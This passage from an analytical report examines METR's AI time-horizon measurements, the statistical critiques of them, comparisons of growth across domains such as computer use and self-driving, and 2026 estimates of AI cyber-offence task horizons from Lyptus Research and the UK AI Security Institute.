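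By then the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the newest models. A horizon can be measured only if a model solves some tasks and fails others, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the set. METR's interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this leaves it unclear whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

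Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The earlier chart had shown the time horizon doubling about every four months, in line with January's figure of 131 days.

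The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checking helps developers train models in coding and mathematics, but it isn't available for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

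Two tasks are weak evidence about judgement in general, and METR's staff probably set a high bar for work in their own field. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work is needed. A test on which every model scores zero also has no growth rate, so until a model succeeds, the test can't show whether models are getting closer. It can still be useful in a monitor, because the first AI-designed evaluation that METR's researchers want to use would be worth reporting.

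### Is a longer task a harder task?

The method relies on the time people take to complete a task as a measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a technique from school testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. With AI models as the pupils and tasks as the questions, a task's estimated difficulty depends mainly on which models solved it. The researchers could then plot difficulty against human time without assuming the relationship was a straight line.

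Overall, the time a task took humans was a good predictor of its difficulty for the models. But among tasks that took humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, average difficulty barely rose with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The bent line also predicted better than the straight line on families of tasks left out of the fit. The researchers tested two versions of it, and both did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

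This matters less at the current frontier, because the leading models passed 30 minutes before the spring of 2025 and the relationship is close to a straight line above that point. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability, leaving human time out of the final step, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. This suggests that the chart tracks general skill at software tasks quite accurately, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

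Their more troubling warning is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the longest tasks they analysed, which take a person about 30 hours. It could level off again between, say, one week and one month of work. A model that reached the start of that range would then appear to leap ahead after a modest improvement, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show why. METR has now added much longer tasks, so each new version of the set needs checking for flat stretches like this.

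### What happens inside a task

One possible interpretation of the curve is that an agent runs some risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. The curve would then show how many agents have not yet made one after a given time. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that this risk is constant, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Others later fitted different curves and concluded, as Ord did in 2026, that the risk declines as the task goes on.

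The choice matters a lot for long tasks. The table compares the logistic curve from the earlier example with a constant risk. Both have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Human time | Success, logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Success, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

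*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a measured success rate nearer 14% than 0.4% on 16-hour tasks would not imply that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, because the curve of success against task length compares different tasks rather than the same task at several lengths.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are treacherous and half are benign. An agent's chance of still being on track halves every 10 minutes on treacherous tasks and every 160 minutes on benign ones, so the risk is constant within each task. Overall, agents complete 58% of 20-minute tasks and 45% of 40-minute tasks. Someone who treated all the tasks as one kind would conclude from these figures that 58% of agents stay on track for the first 20 minutes, and that 78% of those stay on track for the next 20. The apparent improvement comes entirely from mixing the two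 kinds of task, since hardly any of the successes on longer tasks are on treacherous ones.

Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve is always compatible with a rising risk, and that its slope determines whether it is also compatible with a constant or falling one. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, all three are possible. In the worked example the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the curve cannot show whether the risk is rising, constant or falling.

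Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, a system is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in two runs as to complete a two-hour task once. When plotted against task length, the chance that two runs both succeed should then lie one doubling to the left of the curve for a single run. A smaller gap would point to a risk that rises within the task, as happens when early errors cause later ones. A falling risk would make the gap wider.

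Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In METR's older data, the gap was clearly below one doubling for the five strongest models. This held even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, which rules out some shared technical causes. In the newer data, Zhao could make that comparison for five of the ten strongest models, and three of them showed the same pattern. But the pattern disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people.

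That last result is a reason not to rely much on the finding. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and Zhao stresses that the data can't verify this. The paper has a single author, who credits AI assistants with much of the derivation and code but takes responsibility for checking both. A gap below one doubling could also simply mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty, so that an AI system nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others of the same length. Testing this would require experiments that cut one task to several lengths.

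The negative result is more solid, and it is the one that affects a monitor. The horizon curve can't support the claim that agents become less likely to fail once they are past the early part of a task, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting how a week-long attack would go. The 80% horizon is fragile for a related reason. In an analysis by Jonas Moss that Zhao cites, allowing for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

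### Realistic tasks and representative people

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that its human completion times can be taken at face value. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin disputes both assumptions and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity.

His objection to the tasks draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they require. No task involves working with or competing against other autonomous agents. Few penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a limited resource.

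METR concedes most of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and it found in its own studies that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of having an algorithm score it. But METR presents the horizon as a measurement of one kind of task, while Witkin thinks the chart became famous because of claims that such a measurement can't support.

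He is right about many of the claims people make with the chart, especially those about jobs. The objection matters less for cyber attacks, because a program can often check whether they succeeded. The lack of punishment for mistakes is a more serious gap for cyber attacks, because one clumsy step on a real network can alert the defenders.

How realistic the tasks are could affect how fast the measured task length grows, as well as the length itself. If developers train mainly on work that a program can check, models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on messier ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real research work is widening.

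Witkin also complains that METR takes its human times from an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes these people as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It says their times are probably too long, because they know less about the task than someone doing the equivalent work in a regular job. This addresses their skill and acknowledges one bias, but it doesn't address the size of the sample. Four attempts are few when people's speeds vary widely. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. These long tasks determine the horizons of the most capable models.

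### Level or growth rate

The growth rate of the time horizon is safer to use than its level, because many of these errors cancel out. If METR's contractors took three times as long on every task as an experienced insider would, every model's horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

METR's January 2026 revision allows a fair comparison because it estimated the same models on the old and new tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time since 2023 changed by about 20%. Rerunning the same tasks on different software also changed some estimates noticeably. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, although the uncertainty intervals were so wide that this could easily be chance.

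A 20% change in the doubling time still matters. The errors didn't cancel completely, because older models' estimated horizons fell while newer models' rose. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR's estimates of task length were accurate for short tasks and too high for long ones. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 in sixteen months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the 16-hour tasks really take a person 8 hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time was more than five months. Timing people on the longest tasks would therefore improve estimates of the growth rate as well as of the horizons themselves.

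If the horizon doubles every 131 days, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two puts a forecast off by 131 days, a little over four months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at that rate. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, but a regulator whose rule applied to models with horizons above eight hours couldn't have been confident that the rule covered this one.

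Errors in the growth rate have a small effect at first, but the effect accumulates. If the doubling time is 165 days instead of 131, the next doubling comes only 34 days later, but after about four doublings the delay is as large as that from a twofold error in the level. The growth rate is therefore a good basis for forecasting the next year or so and for comparing periods on the same tasks. Neither the growth rate nor the level is reliable enough for a precise forecast several years ahead, so such a forecast should give a range of dates wide enough to cover errors in both.

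## Comparing growth across domains: METR's nine-benchmark study

In July 2025, METR published a study which found that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but growing at similar rates. The study also covered several other domains, mostly by reusing scores that other people had collected, and people still use its terms to discuss domains. METR was still citing it on its main time-horizon page in September 2026, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) repeats its figures for computer use. But the scores behind those figures date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and some of the growth rates rest on an assumption that METR didn't have the data to test.

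### Getting a horizon from a published score

To estimate a time horizon in the usual way, researchers need to know which tasks a model completed and how long each one takes a person. Most published results give only a percentage for the whole benchmark. METR therefore adapted the logistic curve that it uses for software and added a term for lucky guesses. In its usual form, such a curve is:

P(success) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

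As before, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the human time for the task and β is the success slope. The new term, *c*, is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for a task with no options. A model that can solve half of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will score 62.5% on average. Without the correction, its estimated horizon would be too long.

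Some benchmarks report separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions. For these, METR used maximum likelihood, choosing the values of *h* and β that make the observed scores most probable. Success rates at several typical lengths show both where the curve crosses one half and how steeply it falls.

When METR had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it couldn't estimate both β and the horizon. It therefore set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict that score. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model completes 40% of them. The odds of success are 2 to 3, and their natural logarithm is about −0.41. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below two minutes, or about 75 seconds.

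METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it had full results. The estimated horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. There it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high score.

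A wrong slope also distorts the growth rate. Suppose that a year later a new model completes 80% of the same two-minute tasks. With β at 0.6, the horizon has risen from 75 seconds to about 10 minutes, doubling every four months. The same two scores imply a doubling every two months if the true slope is 0.3, and every eight months if it is 1.2. The error matters most for OSWorld and WebArena, the two computer-use benchmarks, because METR had no task-by-task results for either. METR put getting those results first on its list of follow-up work.

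METR also had a rule to exclude any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a fitted slope below 0.25. It judged that success on such a benchmark depended too weakly on how long the tasks take humans for a horizon to be very meaningful. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and a model's 80% horizon would be about 47 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

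For each remaining benchmark, METR kept only the models that had a longer horizon than any before them, and fitted a trend to those.

### Levels and growth rates by benchmark

METR says it used nine existing benchmarks, although its source notes cover eleven datasets. The table leaves out RLBench, a set of robot tasks that METR's written conclusions don't discuss. For most of the software and reasoning benchmarks, the ranges are METR's figures for the whole group. The computer-use times are METR's software horizon of about 100 minutes divided by 40 and by 100.

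| Benchmark | Source of human times | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | Timed professionals; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real code) | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code | 30 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | One researcher's typical times on similar problems | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
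| MATH (contest mathematics) | One researcher's times on a sample of questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Mock AIME (harder contest mathematics) | One researcher's estimate of how candidates should divide a 180-minute exam | 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Average of two experts' times | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
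| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures | About 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to software |
| WebArena (using websites) | Records of people doing the tasks | About 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to software |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds | 0.69 × average time between disengagements | About 20 months |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

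The human time estimates rest on much weaker evidence than those behind METR's software chart. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews, when easy, medium and hard problems took him about 8, 20 and 40 minutes.

Adjusting for human failure can change a task's length even more. If only some people succeed, METR divides the time by the success rate, which gives the total time people would spend, on average, if they tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. On the AIME, a 15-question American competition, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they run from about 5 minutes to 24. But METR also assumed that a strong candidate has a 98% chance of solving the first question and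 a 10% chance of solving the last, so the last question counts as about four hours of work, although the whole exam lasts three hours. METR made no such adjustment to its software suite, because people often failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to models, and it warns that this may make software horizons look short by comparison. The finding that mathematics and software had similar levels is therefore accurate only to within a factor of several.

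Errors of that size are too small to explain the computer-use gap. *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the desktop benchmark, reports that computer science students took a median of 112 seconds per task and got 72% right. Few of the tasks are hard for a person who knows the software. The researchers also examined 550 failures by AI agents and found that more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. Better vision might therefore remove much of the gap quickly, which would be encouraging for developers and worrying for defenders. But poor clicking may not explain the short horizons on WebArena, where models can read the structure of a page as text.

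METR needed a different method for self-driving. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement occurs when the car's software stops driving and the person takes over. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*), which falls to one half at *t* = 0.69*k*. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes.

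Tesla's self-driving progress was slow, at about 0.6 doublings a year. The data came from surveys and phone apps, and drivers may be using the system only on roads where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead, but the data cover only Tesla because Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need. The result is decent evidence about Tesla's product but weak evidence about how fast self-driving as a whole can improve.

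### When length does not measure difficulty

Two kinds of task showed almost no link between size and difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. People can skip through a long video to find the relevant scene, so its length is a poor measure even of human effort.

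METR checked whether irrelevant footage was the cause by running a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs. Success fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the uncertainty interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. For example, someone asked to compare two scenes has to find two scenes, however long they are.

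The other case is harder to explain. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. Higher-priced jobs should take longer, but OpenAI's o1 did about as well on them as on lower-priced ones. In METR (2026), a lead author on the original time-horizon paper writes that he still doesn't know why. SWE-Lancer is close in subject to the software tasks for which human time is a good measure of task size, so a measure that works in one domain may not work in a similar one.

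### From a domain gap to a delay

When two domains grow at the same rate, one trails the other by a fixed amount of time. A 50-fold gap equals log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use would reach software's present level in about 23 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind.

The same calculation works for any gap. The delay is the base-2 logarithm of the gap multiplied by the doubling time of the domain that is behind, and the table gives it in months.

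| Domain gap | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| 50 times | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 100 times | 13 | 27 | 40 |

Raising the gap from 40 to 100 adds only two to eight months to the delay, while raising the doubling time from two months to six triples it. Someone using these figures to plan defences should therefore put more effort into measuring growth in the lagging domain than into measuring the gap precisely.

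The estimated delay also depends on the period used to calculate the growth rate. At the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) gives for software since 2019, a fiftyfold gap would mean a delay of three years. Until someone measures a lagging domain, we can only guess whether that rate or the faster recent one applies to it.

People can now begin to check the study's prediction for computer use. A horizon of two minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would reach 100 minutes in about February 2027. The best OSWorld score in spring 2025 was 42.5%, according to Epoch AI. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, above the students' score.

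METR's own shortcut allows a rough conversion from scores to time horizons. The median OSWorld task took 112 seconds, or 155 after METR's adjustment for failures. If every task were that long and β were 0.6, the earlier score would correspond to a horizon of a little under two minutes and the later one to about 21 minutes. That is three and a half doublings in about 15 months, or about one every four months. At that pace, the computer-use horizon would reach 100 minutes around May 2027, close to the prediction.

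This is encouraging for the study, but it is weak evidence. The same scores would give a doubling time of about two months with a slope of 0.3 and more than eight months with a slope of 1.2. XLANG, the group that maintains the test, also changed it, fixing more than 300 problems before releasing the version on which Claude Fable 5 was tested. Epoch AI says a near-perfect OSWorld score shows that a model can do simple, realistic tasks in a Linux environment. Such a score can't show much about 20-minute tasks, because most of the questions take a person two or three minutes. That is one reason for *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor with tasks of about 1.6 hours.

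### Is a range of two to six months "similar"?

Doubling every two months and doubling every six months aren't similar growth rates in everyday language. Over a year, a horizon grows 64-fold at the first rate and fourfold at the second. If two domains both started at 100 minutes, after a year one would be at about 107 hours and the other at under seven hours, a 16-fold gap. After two years the gap would be 256-fold.

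Some of the spread is probably measurement error. METR says readers should treat each benchmark's result as fairly noisy and put more weight on the overall pattern. So the study doesn't establish that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at science questions or programming, but it also can't rule out differences large enough to upset a two-year plan.

Whether "similar" is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry has treated computer use as safe for the foreseeable future because models can manage only a minute or two of it. The horizon doubles within months and shows no sign of stalling, so the ministry should start preparing whichever end of the range is right. METR's own long-range forecast doesn't depend on a precise rate either. METR predicts that domains with horizons of seconds to minutes may reach days to weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to an eight-hour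 day takes about eight doublings, and reaching a 40-hour week takes about ten. Within five years, a doubling every seven and a half months would be enough for the day, and one every six months would be enough for the week.

A regulator deciding whether a safeguard must be ready in 2027 or 2029 needs more precision than that, as does anyone who wants to rank domains by urgency or skip measuring one domain because another is already tracked. They need a growth rate measured in the domain itself.

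Self-driving would mislead even the ministry, because its horizon grew much more slowly than software's. Tesla's horizon doubled 0.6 times a year, or grew about 1.5-fold annually, while software's doubled every four months, or grew eightfold annually, so the ratio between them changed more than fivefold each year. At Tesla's pace, a two-minute horizon would reach only 16 minutes after five years. METR found no domain, including Tesla's self-driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but a defender facing a 20-month doubling time is in a very different position from one facing a four-month doubling time.

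### What the choice of benchmarks could hide

People who build benchmarks usually want them to be useful for a year or two, so, as METR puts it, they mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do soon. A domain where models score zero for five years is unlikely to get a popular benchmark with a long public leaderboard, and METR needed such leaderboards to draw its trends. The sample could therefore show fast growth almost everywhere even if models were barely improving in many domains.

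Automatic scoring adds to the problem, because developers can train models on anything a program can mark. Tesla's series was the only one that didn't come from a benchmark, which made it the study's only view of real-world progress, and it grew the slowest. With a single case, this may be a coincidence. Rare mistakes also matter a lot in driving, and Tesla's choices could account for much of the difference.

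Computer use was also the only domain in the sample with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up, keep pace or stagnate. Forecasts for these domains would be the most useful to a monitor. The January note adds one more short horizon, only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world, but no trend.

METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing from its benchmarks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. Experienced workers graded answers from 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task, including the written parts of management and healthcare, by judging whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The models got all the necessary information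 in the prompt and had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so the study covers writing a care plan but not looking after a patient.

Task length mattered surprisingly little. Across all the tasks, making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. When the researchers refitted METR's software data, they got 1.08, four times as steep. Personal care had the steepest slope of any job family, at 0.39 per tenfold increase, or 0.12 per doubling, which is still well below METR's cut-off of 0.25 per doubling. Management's slope was 0.28 per tenfold increase, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope for healthcare practitioners from zero. These figures pool many models, which can flatten a curve, but fitting the models separately didn't generally make it steeper.

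By METR's rule, then, time horizon is probably the wrong measure for most of this work. Using it anyway gives a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's figure for software. Yet over the same period, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to 70%. At that pace, the failure rate would take more than two years to halve.

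Both figures describe the same progress. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success moves the point where it crosses 60% far to the right. The doubling time was even shorter, 1.6 months, when the researchers counted only answers better than an average worker's, although failures at that standard were falling more slowly. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in the success rate. A monitor that compared doubling times alone would show AI improving faster at office work than at software, mostly because the slopes differ.

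### A constant gap on one scale can close on another

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the choice of measurement can also determine whether a gap persists. They ask whether models trained on a small fixed budget will catch up with the most expensive ones, but the mathematics applies just as well to two domains. Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model fails at each one with probability ε, independently of the others. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate *q* is:

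*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln *q* / ε

For a 50% success rate, *n* is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The independence assumption is as crude here as it was for cyber attacks, but it is enough to show the effect. In the table, the error rate falls by a factor of 50 in both domains.

| | Error per step | 50% horizon | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading domain, now | 0.1% | 693 steps | 99% |
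| Lagging domain, now | 5% | 14 steps | 60% |
| Leading domain, later | 0.002% | About 34,700 steps | 99.98% |
| Lagging domain, later | 0.1% | 693 steps | 99% |

The horizons are about 50-fold apart at both dates, but the difference on the ten-step task has shrunk from 39 percentage points to less than one. If the harm a defender worries about takes ten steps, the lagging domain has practically caught up for that harm, and a chart showing a steady 50-fold gap would be falsely reassuring.

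Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangers do work like this, with most of the harm coming once a model passes a fixed level. Their examples include automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Other dangers have no natural ceiling because they grow with, for example, the number of targets an attacker can handle at once or how quickly a model can adapt to active defenders. For those, a widening gap between domains can still matter. The people running a monitor have to decide which kind of danger they are watching for before they can say whether a domain gap is good news.

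### What survives if capability has no equal units

The essay that compared the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ makes the same objection to time horizons. It argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, which looks unremarkable. The measurements alone can't establish which scale gives the right picture.

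The essay also offers a possible explanation for the exponential growth. If the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, steady progress in ability would appear as repeated doubling of the time horizon.

Minutes, unlike index points, have a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring to an external scale the key idea of METR's chart. It lets a minister compare an hour's work by an engineer with an hour's work by a clerk. This supports using the horizon to describe what models can do, but equal doubling times in two domains don't establish equal progress in ability, because lengthening a task may add more difficulty in one domain than in the other. Within software, difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Time horizons for computer use have been rising through that range since 2025. If difficulty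 is equally flat there, some of the rapid growth may have required little improvement in ability, but checking this would take the task-by-task results that METR lacked.

As with the index, comparisons of order hold on any sensible scale. For example, models in early 2025 could do longer software tasks than computer-use tasks, and the best OSWorld agents of 2026 are better than those of 2025. Whether a model can do a particular task also doesn't depend on the scale.

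Observed delays between domains also don't depend on the scale used for human time, and they are more useful to a monitor. GPT-4 had a software horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, while the computer-use horizon was still roughly two minutes in March 2025, so computer use was at least two years behind. Redrawing the chart with logarithms, squares or any other increasing function of human time would change the fiftyfold ratio and the four-month doubling time, but not the delay, because both domains would still pass each level on the same dates.

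The date on which computer use will reach 100 minutes is less certain, because it assumes that the trend stays straight on a logarithmic scale, and the objection is that nothing guarantees this. A monitor can still publish such a date, provided it also records when each domain actually passes 5 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, and revises the forecast if those dates start to come later than predicted.

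## Checking the comparison against domain measurements from 2026

METR's 2025 comparison found that time horizons grew at similar rates across domains but were at very different levels. It had no separate series for cyber offence. Researchers have since estimated time horizons for offensive security several times, so that domain is the best place to check whether the pattern holds beyond the benchmarks METR used. OpenAI has also published figures on how well agents do the work its own researchers give them. Those figures are messier, and they raise doubts about the growth rate as well as the level.

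### Cyber offence: better agreement on growth than on level

The earliest estimate is rough. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five existing cyber benchmarks, using mostly estimated human times and one attempt per task. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) puts the doubling time at roughly five months and the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes. METR's software horizons were already well over an hour by then. Peters later agreed that the human times he had used to anchor his estimates might explain much of that difference.

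Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, repeated the exercise in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

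The two studies have similar growth rates since 2024 but very different time horizons. If the six-minute horizon of June 2025 had kept doubling every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when both of those models came out. Lyptus's figure is ten times that. Models may have improved faster than the trend in those eight months, but differences in the tasks and the human times probably account for most of the gap. Since two studies of the same domain can differ by a factor of ten, a tenfold gap between two domains is weak evidence of a real difference unless the same people measured both.

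Estimates of the software level also vary, but by less. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models in 2025 completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time. That suggests a 50% horizon of around an hour, whereas METR's estimates for GPT-5 were between two and four hours.

A model's measured level depends partly on how much computing the testers allow. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes). When it raised the budget to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured.

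A fixed token budget also makes progress look slower than it is if newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. AISI has seen this pattern in its cyber ranges, and Lyptus thinks its own estimates understate the rate of progress. If ten million tokens instead lengthened every model's horizon 3.4-fold, the trend line would move up but its slope wouldn't change.

Lyptus and METR both report results for Claude Opus 4.6, so the two domains can be compared on one model. METR's central estimate for software was 12 hours, about four times Lyptus's cyber figure. But the lower bound of METR's interval was 5 hours, and the larger token budget made almost as much difference as the whole gap. Cyber offence may therefore have trailed software modestly in early 2026, or hardly at all. Either way, the gap was far smaller than the 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use.

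The growth rates are similar only in the loose sense that METR's study used. If cyber horizons kept doubling every 5.7 months and software horizons every four months, software would pull further ahead by a factor of three or four in two years.

### The UK institute's changing estimate

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, uses the stricter 80% horizon. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gave them a simple harness.

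Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% cyber-offence horizon of 16 minutes. METR's two estimates of the model's 50% software horizon were 122 and 164 minutes. If the success slope were 0.6, its 80% software horizon would be roughly 25 to 33 minutes, so cyber offence is again behind software by a factor of about two or less.

The growth rate has been harder to pin down. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came later, were both well above even the faster trend.

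A planner who relied on these rates would have expected models to reach eight hours much too late. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in October 2025, models needed 4.9 doublings to get there, which would have taken until early 2029 at the November rate or September 2027 at the February rate. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

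Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has only a few human timings for them, so those results don't establish an eight-hour horizon with any precision. They still suggest that the faster forecast was wrong by more than a year. A doubling time fitted to a few models is better evidence about the recent past than about the next release.

The same results left the suite unable to measure the best models. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit therefore lets AISI keep reporting horizons, but they understate the models' capabilities, perhaps by a lot. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times what the horizon tests allow.

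AISI compared its cyber trend with the software trend by recalculating METR's 80% horizons over the same period. The software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview was far above AISI's cyber trend but barely changed the software trend. This is some evidence that cyber offence advanced more in the spring of 2026 than its usual relationship with software would predict. It isn't conclusive, because both sets of tasks were near the limit of what they could measure, and AISI and METR tested slightly different models.

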